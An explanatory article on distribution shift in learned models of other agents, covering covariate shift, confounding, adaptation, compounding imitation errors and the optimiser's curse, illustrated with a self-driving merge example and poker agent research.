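# Distribution shift in learned models of other agents, and how data collection affects it

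## Learning a model of another agent from interaction

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with predicting what other decision-makers will do. These can be people or programs, such as a driver in the next lane, an opponent at poker, a student using tutoring software, or a teammate in robot soccer. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) traced the idea to the beginnings of game theory. Often a program learns the predictive model from records of past interaction, and an agent then plans its actions around the predictions.

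Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It affects all kinds of learned models, because the world changes after the data is collected. With a model of other agents, using the model can also cause shift. The agent using it changes its behaviour because of the predictions, the people and programs around that agent respond to the change, and the training data may contain no examples of those responses.

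The *ego agent* learns a model of another agent and uses that model to plan. The *other agent* is the person or machine whose behaviour the ego agent tries to predict, and the *agent model* is the learned function that makes the predictions.

### The loop

A car may have to leave its lane because trucks block the road ahead, while another driver approaches from slightly behind in the lane to its left. The car can let the driver pass and merge behind, or move in ahead and rely on the driver to slow down. Moving in ahead saves time if the driver makes room but is dangerous otherwise, so the car needs some model of the driver. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a situation of this kind to compare different sorts of agent model.

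The car follows a policy, or rule for choosing actions, while its interactions are recorded. This is the *data-collection policy*. Suppose it is cautious and always waits for the driver to pass. An engineer fits an agent model to the recordings, and a planner then searches for the course of action that gives the car the highest reward if the driver behaves as the model predicts. This search produces a new policy. When the car follows it, the new interactions have different gaps, speeds and reactions from the driver. The engineer may add these interactions to the data and repeat the process, or may simply deploy the car. Interactions recorded while the ego agent follows its current policy are *on-policy data*. Old logs, or recordings of people interacting with other people, are *off-policy data*.

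Control engineers know this loop from modelling machines. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the usual practice. Engineers collect a batch of data, fit a model, derive a controller and try it on the real system. If it performs badly, they collect more data where the model needs improving. In the paper's example of a simulated helicopter, a model fitted to flights near the desired path can be accurate there but poor where the new controller steers the helicopter.

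Unlike a helicopter, other agents adapt to changes in the ego agent's behaviour, and even a change towards caution can cause them to do so. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, considered a robot moving among agents that plan around it. The robot first navigates with a controller that ignores prediction error. From recordings of these interactions, the engineer computes a safety margin that covers the prediction error with a chosen probability, and the robot switches to a controller that respects the margin. The other agents then move differently because the robot keeps its distance, so the margin that was valid for the old interactions carries no guarantee for the new ones. Binny and Dixit called this "endogenous distribution shift"; the broader term *policy-induced shift* covers any change in the data distribution caused by a change in the ego agent's policy.

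Some training methods repeat this loop many times. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each learner fits models of the agents it meets by regression on its own past interactions with them. It freezes these models, improves its policy against them for a set number of steps, and then refits them. Freezing keeps the training target fixed, but the policy can drift away from the data the models were fitted to until the next refit.

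### Notation

At each step $t$ both agents are in a situation $s_t$. The ego agent takes action $a_t$ and the other agent takes action $b_t$. The *history* is everything up to the present choice:

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, b_0, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}, s_t).$$

A policy assigns a probability to each available action given the history $h$. The ego agent's policy is $\pi(a \mid h)$ and the other agent's is $\sigma(b \mid h)$. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that the history matters even when the present situation is fully visible, because the other agent's policy is hidden and past behaviour is the evidence about it. The agent model is an estimate $\hat\sigma_\theta(b \mid h)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Albrecht and Stone use a broader definition, in which a model may also predict a goal, a plan, or a label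 such as "aggressive".

The two policies together determine how likely each history is. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting situations and $P$ describes the physics, then

$$\Pr_{\pi,\sigma}(h_t) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\,\sigma(b_k \mid h_k)\,P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, b_k).$$

For the ego agent, $\sigma$ is part of the environment. In the formal set-up of *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026), the physics and rewards stay fixed, but a change in the other agent's behaviour alters how the environment responds to the ego agent.

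Fitting means choosing $\theta$ so that the model gives high probability to the actions the other agent took. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of histories that come up when the ego agent follows $\pi$ and the other agent follows $\sigma$. The expected prediction loss under $\pi$ is

$$L_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_\pi,\; b \sim \sigma(\cdot \mid h)}\left[-\log \hat\sigma_\theta(b \mid h)\right],$$

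which is large when the model thought the actual action improbable. With $\pi_0$ as the data-collection policy, the engineer picks

$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta L_{\pi_0}(\theta).$$

The planner then computes a *best response* to the model, the policy $\pi_1$ that would earn the most if $\hat\sigma_{\theta_0}$ were the other agent's true policy. The loss that matters is now $L_{\pi_1}(\theta_0)$, which keeps the same parameters but averages over the histories that $\pi_1$ brings about, and the fitting step did not use those histories. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) draws a parallel distinction for payoff instead of prediction loss, between expected payoff under the historical distribution and expected payoff under the distribution that arises once the policy is in use and others have responded to it.

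How far apart can the two losses be? Divide the probability of a history under $\pi_1$ by its probability under $\pi_0$. The physics and the other agent's policy cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{\Pr_{\pi_1,\sigma}(h_t)}{\Pr_{\pi_0,\sigma}(h_t)} = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \frac{\pi_1(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

The engineer can in principle correct for the difference by giving more weight to the histories that $\pi_0$ rarely produced, as long as $\pi_0$ sometimes took every action that $\pi_1$ takes. If $\pi_0$ never took one of those actions, the denominator is zero and the data contains no histories with that action to reweight. The cancellation also assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same and that the history contains everything both agents were responding to. Neither assumption is safe, so covariate shift, confounding and adaptation need separate treatment.

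### Kinds of agent model

The simplest agent model counts how often the other agent has taken each action. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player assumes that the opponent draws actions at random with the frequencies seen so far. A more capable version keeps separate counts for each situation, but there can be too many situations to count well. Albrecht and Stone noted that if the counts depend on the last $n$ observations and each can take $m$ values, the table may need $m^n$ entries. Five observations with ten values each could require 100,000 entries. Most entries then hold little or no data, and the designer has to decide what the model predicts there.

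*Behaviour cloning* replaces the table with a function, usually a neural network, fitted to the recorded actions by supervised learning. Swamy and colleagues call this the black-box approach. Their network predicted the driver's plan from the recent behaviour of both cars, the current state and the ego car's plan. Unlike a table, which can have empty entries, a network returns an output for any input. For inputs far from anything in the recordings, that output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

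Type-based models start from a list of complete candidate policies $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$, which an expert may have written down or a program may have learned from earlier opponents. The ego agent gives each type a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as actions come in:

$$\Pr(k \mid h_t) \propto \Pr(k)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \sigma_k(b_i \mid h_i).$$

Inferring another agent's type from a list of candidates can be very quick, because a few actions may single out the right type. That type then supplies predictions for situations that have not yet come up in the current interaction. However, the probabilities assigned to the types are relative. Albrecht and Stone stressed that all of the probability can settle on one type even when it is badly wrong, because it only has to explain the observations better than the others on the list.

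A *theory-of-mind model* assumes that the other agent has goals. Swamy and colleagues gave their modelled driver a reward of the form $\theta^{\top}\phi$, where the features $\phi$ include closeness to other cars, position in the lane and forward progress, and the weights $\theta$ express how much the driver cares about each. The program infers the weights from recorded driving, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and predicts that the driver will do whatever maximises the resulting reward. A driver who dislikes being close to other cars in one situation presumably dislikes it in another, which gives some reason to expect the predictions to hold in new situations. They can fail if the model's assumptions are wrong, and some of these are strong, such as the assumption in this version that the driver knows the ego car's plan in advance.

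All four kinds predict actions. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) instead computed a portfolio of responses before play began, then estimated during play only how much each would earn against the current opponent. Their game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player can face about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ distinguishable decision points, far too many to estimate an opponent's habits at each. Their method has only as many unknowns as there are responses in the portfolio, however complicated the opponent is. The resulting agent would have won the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition's event for exploiting opponents.

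Payoff estimates still depend on how the data was collected. The program could estimate the value of a response it was not currently playing by reweighting hands it had played with a different one, but Bard and colleagues warned that this estimate can be biased if the response includes action sequences that the strategy in play would never produce. The denominator of the weight is again zero for those sequences. Playing a mixture of the whole portfolio avoids this problem, but the program then sometimes plays responses that do badly.

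### Why waiting teaches little about merging

In the earlier example, every recording shows the car waiting while the other driver keeps going and passes. These recordings fit both a driver who would brake if the car moved in ahead and one who would hold speed and honk. The two drivers behave identically while the car waits, so a model of the first and a model of the second have exactly the same loss $L_{\pi_0}$, and the fitting step provides no basis for choosing between them. Their losses differ only on histories in which the car moves in, and $\pi_0$ gives those histories probability zero.

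More recordings of the same kind don't help. If a type-based model has the two drivers as its types, each recorded action multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds stay the same after any number of passes. Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, made this point more generally about poker programs that explore first and exploit later. If such a program plays a poorly chosen strategy while exploring, it can miss parts of the opponent's behaviour however long it explores. In one of Bard's examples, a program explored with an approximate equilibrium strategy, which is a sound way to avoid losing, but sometimes did poorly because that strategy did not probe enough of the opponent's behaviour.

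Where there is no data, a model's predictions come from its built-in assumptions. Swamy and colleagues first trained a black-box model and a theory-of-mind model on data from a driver alone on the road. The two models made very similar predictions but differed in how those predictions changed with the ego car's plan. In the black-box model, the driver's behaviour hardly depended on what the car did, so the planner found no way to make room for the car and merged behind the driver. The theory-of-mind model had a built-in assumption that the driver avoids collisions, so it predicted that the driver would yield, and the planner merged in front.

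Merging in front was the better plan in that simulation, and the theory-of-mind model led to that plan even though its data contained no merges. But the simulated driver in this first experiment matched the model's assumptions exactly. With a driver who honks rather than making room, the same assumption could have sent the car into a gap that was not going to open. A black-box model that plans to wait has a different problem, because waiting produces more recordings of waiting.

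### Open-loop tests and closed-loop use

An engineer who checked the waiting car's model in the usual way would probably notice none of this. The usual check is an *open-loop test*, which scores the model's predictions of what happens in held-out recordings. The predictions cannot change the recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems, describes such tests as cheap, repeatable and useful for measuring how well a model fits logged behaviour, but unable to measure accumulating errors, interaction between agents or recovery from mistakes. In *closed-loop use*, the ego agent acts on the predictions, and its actions affect what the model must predict next. In the notation above, an open-loop test on held-out recordings estimates $L_{\pi_0}(\theta_0)$, while the loss in closed-loop use is $L_{\pi_1}(\theta_0)$.

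The same distinction applies when the recording is the standard for the ego agent's own driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a logged trajectory as what one human driver did under one interaction history. If the car deviates slightly from that trajectory, following the rest of it may no longer be feasible, let alone desirable.

Some tests are only partly closed-loop. In the driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego car moves freely and receives simulated observations that match its new position, while the surrounding cars replay their recorded paths. This tests whether the ego car can cope with views created by its own driving, but not whether other drivers would make room for it, because the replayed cars don't react. In fully closed-loop simulators, an algorithm controls the other cars, so the test's realism depends on that algorithm,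 which is itself an agent model.

Engineers also train robots with models of people in place of real people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that generate human actions without regard to the robot from interactive models that respond to it. A model of the first kind can reproduce recorded behaviour closely, yet a car learning to merge may learn nothing from it about how to make a driver yield. Jiang and colleagues also found that a model's resemblance to recorded behaviour did not reliably predict how well a robot performed after training with it, although developers mostly measure this resemblance.

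## How the agent's own policy changes what the model must predict

The loss in use, $L_{\pi_1}(\theta_0)$, can exceed the loss on the recordings, $L_{\pi_0}(\theta_0)$, for three reasons. In *covariate shift*, the other agent reacts to each situation as before, but the situations come up at different rates. In *confounding*, a variable missing from the model's input influenced both what the ego agent did in the recordings and how the other agent responded. In *adaptation*, the other agent changes its behaviour in response to the ego agent's policy.

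Researchers often use "distribution shift" for all of these. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) recommend specifying which mechanism changed. If a new policy merely leads an agent into situations that its data covers poorly, they treat that as a data coverage problem, because the environment itself may be unchanged.

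Some invented numbers for the merge help distinguish the three. Half of the drivers in the next lane are attentive and yield with probability 0.9 when the car moves in. The rest are inattentive and yield with probability 0.2. If the car moves in front of every driver, they yield at an average rate of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. Suppose that, compared with waiting, a merge saves ten seconds if the driver yields and loses twenty if the driver doesn't. Merging is then worthwhile only if more than two thirds of drivers yield, and at 0.55 the car loses an average of 3.5 seconds per attempt.

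### Covariate shift

Suppose that the other agent's policy $\sigma$ is fixed and the model receives everything that $\sigma$ depends on. The probability that history $h$ occurs and the other agent then takes action $b$ is $\Pr_{\pi,\sigma}(h)\,\sigma(b \mid h)$. Dividing by the probability of the history gives

$$P_\pi(b \mid h) = \frac{\Pr_{\pi,\sigma}(h)\,\sigma(b \mid h)}{\Pr_{\pi,\sigma}(h)} = \sigma(b \mid h).$$

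The ego policy $\pi$ appears only in $\Pr_{\pi,\sigma}(h)$, which cancels. Two ego policies can produce very different distributions over histories, but after any history that both reach, the other agent's actions have the same probabilities. A model that matched $\sigma$ on every history would not need refitting when the ego agent changed its policy.

Real models match $\sigma$ well only where they have enough data. Suppose drivers yield with probability 0.55 in ordinary gaps and 0.3 in close ones, and that a safety driver, who is at the wheel while the car records data, picks merges without regard to who is in the other lane. Only one logged merge in a hundred uses a close gap. The planner's new policy takes the first gap it finds, and 40% of those are close. The overall yield rate falls from about 0.55 to $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, even though drivers respond to each kind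 of gap as they did before.

A model that takes the size of the gap as an input can get this right, but a log of 1,000 merges contains only about ten in close gaps. An estimate from ten cases has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily come out at 0.45 or 0.15. This error has little effect on the model's score on the recordings, where close gaps make up 1% of the score, but a large effect when the policy uses close gaps 40% of the time. With 100,000 merges from the same safety driver, the log would contain about 1,000 close gaps and the standard error would drop to about 0.014.

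### Confounding

Setting close gaps aside, suppose the safety driver looks at the other driver's face before merging and merges only in front of attentive people. The car logs positions and speeds but not faces. In the log, 90% of drivers yield to a merge, so the fitted model predicts a 0.9 probability of yielding, and the planner estimates that each merge will save seven seconds. When the car merges in front of everybody, only 55% of drivers yield and the car loses time.

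The invariance argument fails here because the model doesn't receive everything that $\sigma$ depends on. Attentiveness is part of the full history $h$, while the model's input is a summary $x$, consisting of positions, speeds and the fact that the car moved in. The best possible prediction from $x$ is an average over all the histories that share that summary:

$$P_\pi(b \mid x) = \sum_{h} \sigma(b \mid h)\,P_\pi(h \mid x).$$

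The drivers' reactions $\sigma(b \mid h)$ are the same under every ego policy, but the weights $P_\pi(h \mid x)$ depend on who was in the other lane when the car merged, which the safety driver decided. If the safety driver always merges in front of attentive drivers but only sometimes in front of inattentive ones, attentive drivers will be overrepresented in the logged merges.

| How often the safety driver merges in front of an inattentive driver | Attentive share of logged merges | Yield rate in the log | Yield rate if the car always merges |
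|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One time in four | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| One time in ten | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Never | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A safety driver who is better at judging people makes the model more optimistic. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows the same pattern in a small decision problem. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Hugging whichever bear appears therefore gives 0.25 on average. But if the agent's past policy mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model that receives the actions but not the type of bear learns that a visit followed by a hug gives nearly 1. A planner using this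 model goes to the forest, where even the best policy averages only 0.5. Across 500 randomly generated policies, the model's estimates became more unrealistic as the policy that produced the data improved. Rezende and colleagues explain that any information the policy used and the model lacks is a confounder for that model.

Adding a camera that records faces would help with the merge only if the safety driver sometimes merged in front of inattentive people. The engineer could then estimate separate yield rates for attentive and inattentive drivers and average them, weighted by each group's share of drivers on the road. If the safety driver never did this, the camera would usefully reveal that the log contains no such merges, but the engineer still couldn't estimate the 0.2.

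Confounding also disappears if the hidden factor has no influence on the ego agent's choice. If a safety driver decided each merge by tossing a coin, the log would show a yield rate of 0.55 even without a camera. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use a related condition to argue that an agent learning from its own experience is usually safe from confounding. They show that if the recorded observations include every direct cause of the action, the outcome has the same probability whether somebody observes the action or imposes it. An agent normally has access to the information its own policy used, but may lack the information another driver used. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front, but the learner trains on drone footage in which tail lights aren't visible.

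That argument doesn't cover a network that discards part of its input. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze where a coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals will give a reward. A trained agent always takes one route after green and another after purple, so its location is enough to predict the reward, and the network can ignore the signal. When they added ice that pushed the agents from one route to the other, agents trained only on data from their current policy could no longer choose the right goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this effect, called policy confounding, from the confounding usually studied in imitation learning, where the learner does not help create the misleading correlation.

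An agent model could fail in the same way. If the safety driver merges only after the other driver has slowed down, the merge implies that the other driver slowed, and a network can fit the log while ignoring the other driver's earlier speed. Although the engineer supplied the whole history, the summary $x$ in the formula is effectively whatever the network retained from it.

### Observing an action and setting it

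The figure of 0.9 is a correct answer to a different question. Someone who watches the safety driver move in can infer that the other driver is attentive, and should expect that driver to yield with probability 0.9. When a planner makes the car move in regardless, the move carries no information about the other driver. Causal theory writes $do(a)$ for an action set from outside, independently of what would normally have led to it. With $a$ for the merge, $b$ for yielding and $z$ for whether the driver is attentive,

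$$P(b \mid a) = \sum_z P(b \mid z, a)\,P(z \mid a) = 0.9,$$

$$P(b \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(b \mid z, a)\,P(z) = 0.55.$$

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the kinds of driver. A prediction of the form $P(b \mid a)$ is called *observational*, and one of the form $P(b \mid do(a))$ is called *interventional*.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a program trained to predict an expert's behaviour starts to act in the expert's place. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize, so every opened box in the data contains a prize. A program that imitates the expert without this knowledge picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the true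 probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They distinguish it from the usual problem of confounded observational data because it arises when a program takes its own output as evidence, but the arithmetic is the same as for the merge.

Repeated choices can make the delusion worse. Their next example has five slot machines, the best of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A somewhat unreliable expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should reduce by a factor of three the odds that machine 3 is best, compared with any other machine. But an imitator that treats its own choice as the expert's first multiplies those odds by six, so they end up doubled after the loss. In the sample runs Ortega and colleagues published,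 the imitator settled on a wrong machine in two out of three. When it treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

The right prediction depends on the new policy, and it is not always 0.55. A car that could recognise attentive drivers itself and merged only in front of them would again see a yield rate of 0.9. Rezende and colleagues make the same point about the bears. Deciding in advance to hug gives an average reward of 0.25, but an agent that looks at the bear first averages 0.5. The planner therefore has to predict the consequences of a whole policy, including what the policy responds to.

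### Predictions that depend on a whole plan

Driving software often has to predict how other people will react to a plan several seconds long. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Such a model takes the ego car's future path as an input. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), developers train these models on the path the ego car actually took, but give them candidate paths from a planner in deployment.

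This can go wrong even without a hidden trait such as attentiveness. Suppose the safety driver signals, then moves in only if the other driver slows down, which 55% of drivers do. The other driver then slows down in every recording of the sequence "signal, then move in". A model that receives the whole sequence predicts that drivers will slow down with probability 1, but if the car commits to the sequence in advance, only 55% of them will.

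In the notation used so far, and with deterministic physics to keep the formulas short, a model that observes the whole sequence of ego actions learns

$$P_\pi(b_{0:T-1} \mid a_{0:T-1}, s_0) \propto \prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \sigma(b_k \mid h_k)\,\pi(a_k \mid h_k),$$

whereas the planner needs

$$P(b_{0:T-1} \mid do(a_{0:T-1}), s_0) = \prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \sigma(b_k \mid h_k).$$

The data-collection policy $\pi$ remains in the observational formula because each recorded ego action was partly a reaction to what the other driver had just done. Later ego actions therefore carry information about earlier actions by the other driver.

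*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) showed how dangerous this can be by simulating two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. A human drove one at 8 metres per second and a robot drove the other at 5. The human would normally go first, but the robot considered accelerating hard to get through ahead. In the simulated data both cars drove like humans, and a human in the robot's position would seldom accelerate like that unless the other car was already giving way. So the observational prediction was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot carried out the plan, some simulated humans did not yield, and those who did started braking much later than predicted.

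Tang and colleagues then tested Trajectron++, a neural network for predicting paths, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. They divided the ego car's next six seconds of movement into two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other road users' first two seconds. The two later parts should have contributed nothing, since nobody can react to movements that haven't happened. In the original network, each contributed about a third as much as the first. After Tang and colleagues stopped this information from reaching the prediction, the later parts' contribution fell to roughly zero.

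The leak can also improve a model's test score. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of *MotionLM*, a predictor from the self-driving company Waymo. In the first, other road users react only to the ego car's past movements, while the second receives the ego car's entire path. The main accuracy score was 3.7% higher in the first version and 8.2% higher in the second than for predictions that ignored the ego path. Seff and colleagues attribute much of the extra accuracy to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. For example, when the ego car is stopped behind another car in recordings, it moves off after the front car does. A model given the whole path may therefore predict that the front car will move if the ego car drives forward. A planner relying on that prediction would cause a collision.

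Some planners still use predictions of this kind. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) gives its model the planned ego path, on the grounds that road users respond to what they expect the ego car to do. But people can anticipate the car's actions only from what they see, such as a turn signal or a drift towards the lane marking. A step-by-step model can include those cues because they are already in the history.

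In *CaFe*, Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) measured how much private information leaks between cars in traffic simulators that accept written instructions for individual cars. They gave some cars private instructions, such as to cut in late, and recorded the result. They then removed the instructions and ran the scene again with the same random numbers, while the instructed cars repeated the same movements. Any change in the other cars must have come from information that those cars should not have had. After eight seconds, 82.7% of nearby moving cars had shifted by more than half a metre in a design that shared the instructions with every car, compared with 26.7% in a design that shared only the cars' internal future plans. Their own design, which blocks both routes, had no measurable leak and was about as realistic on a standard benchmark.

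Respecting the order of events doesn't remove confounding by hidden traits. A step-by-step model trained on the choosy safety driver's log still predicts 0.9, because the safety driver saw the other driver's face before the merge began. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their model learns causal relationships.

### Adaptation

So far the drivers have followed a fixed $\sigma$. Now suppose that the car always merges but brakes whenever a driver refuses to yield, and that people in the area learn this. Attentive drivers realise they can keep going safely, and their yield rate drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Inattentive drivers stay at 0.2. The overall rate falls from 0.55 to 0.35, even for gaps and speeds that are common in the log.

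The other agent's policy now depends on the ego agent's, which we can write as $\sigma_\pi(b \mid h)$. In the earlier ratio of history probabilities under $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, the other agent's part therefore no longer cancels, and an additional factor remains:

$$\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{\sigma_{\pi_1}(b_k \mid h_k)}{\sigma_{\pi_0}(b_k \mid h_k)}.$$

Recordings made under $\pi_0$ give no information about the numerator unless the engineer assumes a model of how people adapt, such as one from game theory.

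Whether a change counts as adaptation depends partly on what the history includes. If a driver meets the same car every morning and the log covers all their encounters, the driver's learning may follow a fixed rule that takes past encounters as input. That rule is an ordinary $\sigma(b \mid h)$ with a long history, and a new ego policy causes covariate shift over those histories. But a driver may hear about the car from a neighbour, or have met fifty other cars running the same software. The model receives none of this information, so the driver's behaviour appears to change for no reason.

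### What more data from the same policy can fix

Collecting more data under the same policy can correct covariate shift if that policy sometimes reaches the situations that matter, though this may take a long time, as with the close gaps. If the policy never uses close gaps, more data from it will not help, as with the car that always waits.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove confounding. The estimated yield rate is 0.9 after 1,000 merges by the choosy safety driver and still 0.9 after 100,000, while its standard error falls from about 0.01 to about 0.001. The engineer therefore becomes more confident in a prediction that is wrong for the new policy. Ortega and colleagues distinguish confounding from the problem of unfamiliar situations when they discuss DAgger, a method in which an expert demonstrates the right action in situations that the learner itself has reached.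 If unfamiliar situations are the only problem, a learner that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from these extra demonstrations. But when the expert acts on hidden information, learning from recorded demonstrations alone produces a bias that persists however flexible the model is and however much data it has, even if the data contain every possible sequence of events.

When people adapt to an agent's policy, more recordings of the old policy don't help predict how they will respond to the new one. Recordings of the new policy do, once people have had time to get used to it, but these recordings may go out of date when the policy changes again.

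An engineer may notice only that fewer drivers yield than the model predicted. Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying the source of an unknown shift from interaction data as a problem for future research. In the merge, the engineer could narrow down the cause by comparing predicted and observed yield rates within each gap size. If the rates match, the mixture of gaps explains the lower overall rate. If the observed rates are too low from the first day, before drivers could have learned anything about the car, confounding is the more likely explanation. If they start out as predicted and decline over the following weeks, that points to adaptation.

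## Why accuracy on recorded data does not carry over to use

A model of other agents can predict held-out recordings well and still lead to bad decisions, even when the data are unconfounded and the other agents don't adapt. Prediction errors accumulate from one step to the next, and a planner tends to choose plans that look better under the model than they are.

### How errors compound

The basic result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. Behaviour cloning can produce a policy that seldom errs in the situations the expert reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such a policy can still do badly once it has control, because its own actions determine the situations it meets next. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, and the loss at each step is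 at most 1, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. Suppose the first mistake takes the policy somewhere the recordings don't cover, and it never finds its way back. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is

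$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \quad\text{when } \epsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

If a model makes an error on one step per thousand, and every step after its first error is also bad, a run of 100 steps contains 4.9 bad steps on average and a run of 200 steps contains 18.8. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

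The number of mistakes can grow quadratically with the number of steps even if a second mistake can cancel the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the program receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output, so one error can make every later prediction wrong until another error corrects it. The paper's formula for this case gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps at the same error rate, almost as many as when recovery is impossible.

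When a model is trained to predict another agent, that agent is the "expert" it imitates. To plan several seconds ahead, a self-driving car uses the model to predict another driver's next action, computes the resulting situation, and feeds that situation back into the model. After one bad prediction, the model may be extrapolating from a situation that no real driver would have produced. A car that replans ten times a second starts each plan from what its sensors detect, so an error in one plan doesn't pass directly into the next. But the error may already have changed what the car did, and therefore the situation in which the next plan starts.

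Mistakes are easier to recover from in some tasks than in others. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the policy errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. An expert can correct a car that has drifted slightly within its lane in a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the car is in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps remaining, which makes the bound quadratic again. The linear bound also requires a low error rate in the situations the policy reaches itself. Recordings of the expert can't guarantee this, which is one reason to collect data on-policy.

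*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no training method can prevent the performance gap between learner and expert from growing with the square of the task length $T$, even if the learner can query the expert interactively. More data does reduce the gap. With a deterministic expert, $|S|$ possible situations and $N$ recorded runs, behaviour cloning keeps it to the order of $|S|T^2/N$, so a task twice as long needs about four times as many recordings for the same guarantee.

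### How planners find a model's mistakes

A cloned policy encounters its errors by accident, whereas a planner searches many possible plans for the one with the best predicted outcome. That prediction can be favorable either because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Let $J(p)$ be the true value of plan $p$ and $\hat J(p)$ the model's estimate, and suppose that each estimate is correct on average. If $\hat p$ is the plan with the highest estimate and $p^*$ is the plan that is really best, then

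$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\hat p)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat J(p^*)] \;=\; J(p^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J(\hat p)].$$

The first inequality holds because the planner chose the plan with the highest estimate, and the last because no plan is better than $p^*$. So on average the chosen plan does no better than predicted, and usually worse, even though each estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

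The merging car shows how large the effect can be. As before, a merge saves ten seconds or loses twenty, so more than two thirds of drivers must yield for merging to save time on average. Suppose the log contains 100 unusual kinds of gap, with ten merges into each, and that drivers yield with probability 0.3 in all of them. Merging into any of these gaps loses eleven seconds on average. A given kind looks worthwhile only if at least seven of its ten drivers yielded, and the chance of that is about 1%. But across 100 kinds, there is a 66% chance that at least one looks worthwhile, and the planner will pick a gap of that kind. If seven drivers yielded there, the predicted saving is one second, but the actual result is an average loss of eleven. An engineer who averaged the predictions over all 100 kinds would probably find them close to the truth.

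A planner that searches more thoroughly is more likely to choose a plan that the model greatly overestimates, because it compares more plans. Sparse data also makes this more likely, because estimates from a few cases vary more. Underestimates are harder to notice, since the planner avoids plans that would have worked. Poker programs that compute a best response to a fitted model of an opponent have the same problem.

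### Prediction error in recordings and in traffic

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how far a predictor's accuracy on recorded data can differ from its accuracy in use. The cause, which the paper calls the "dynamics gap", is that the choice of predictor affects how the car drives and so how other road users respond. Recordings can't show this effect.

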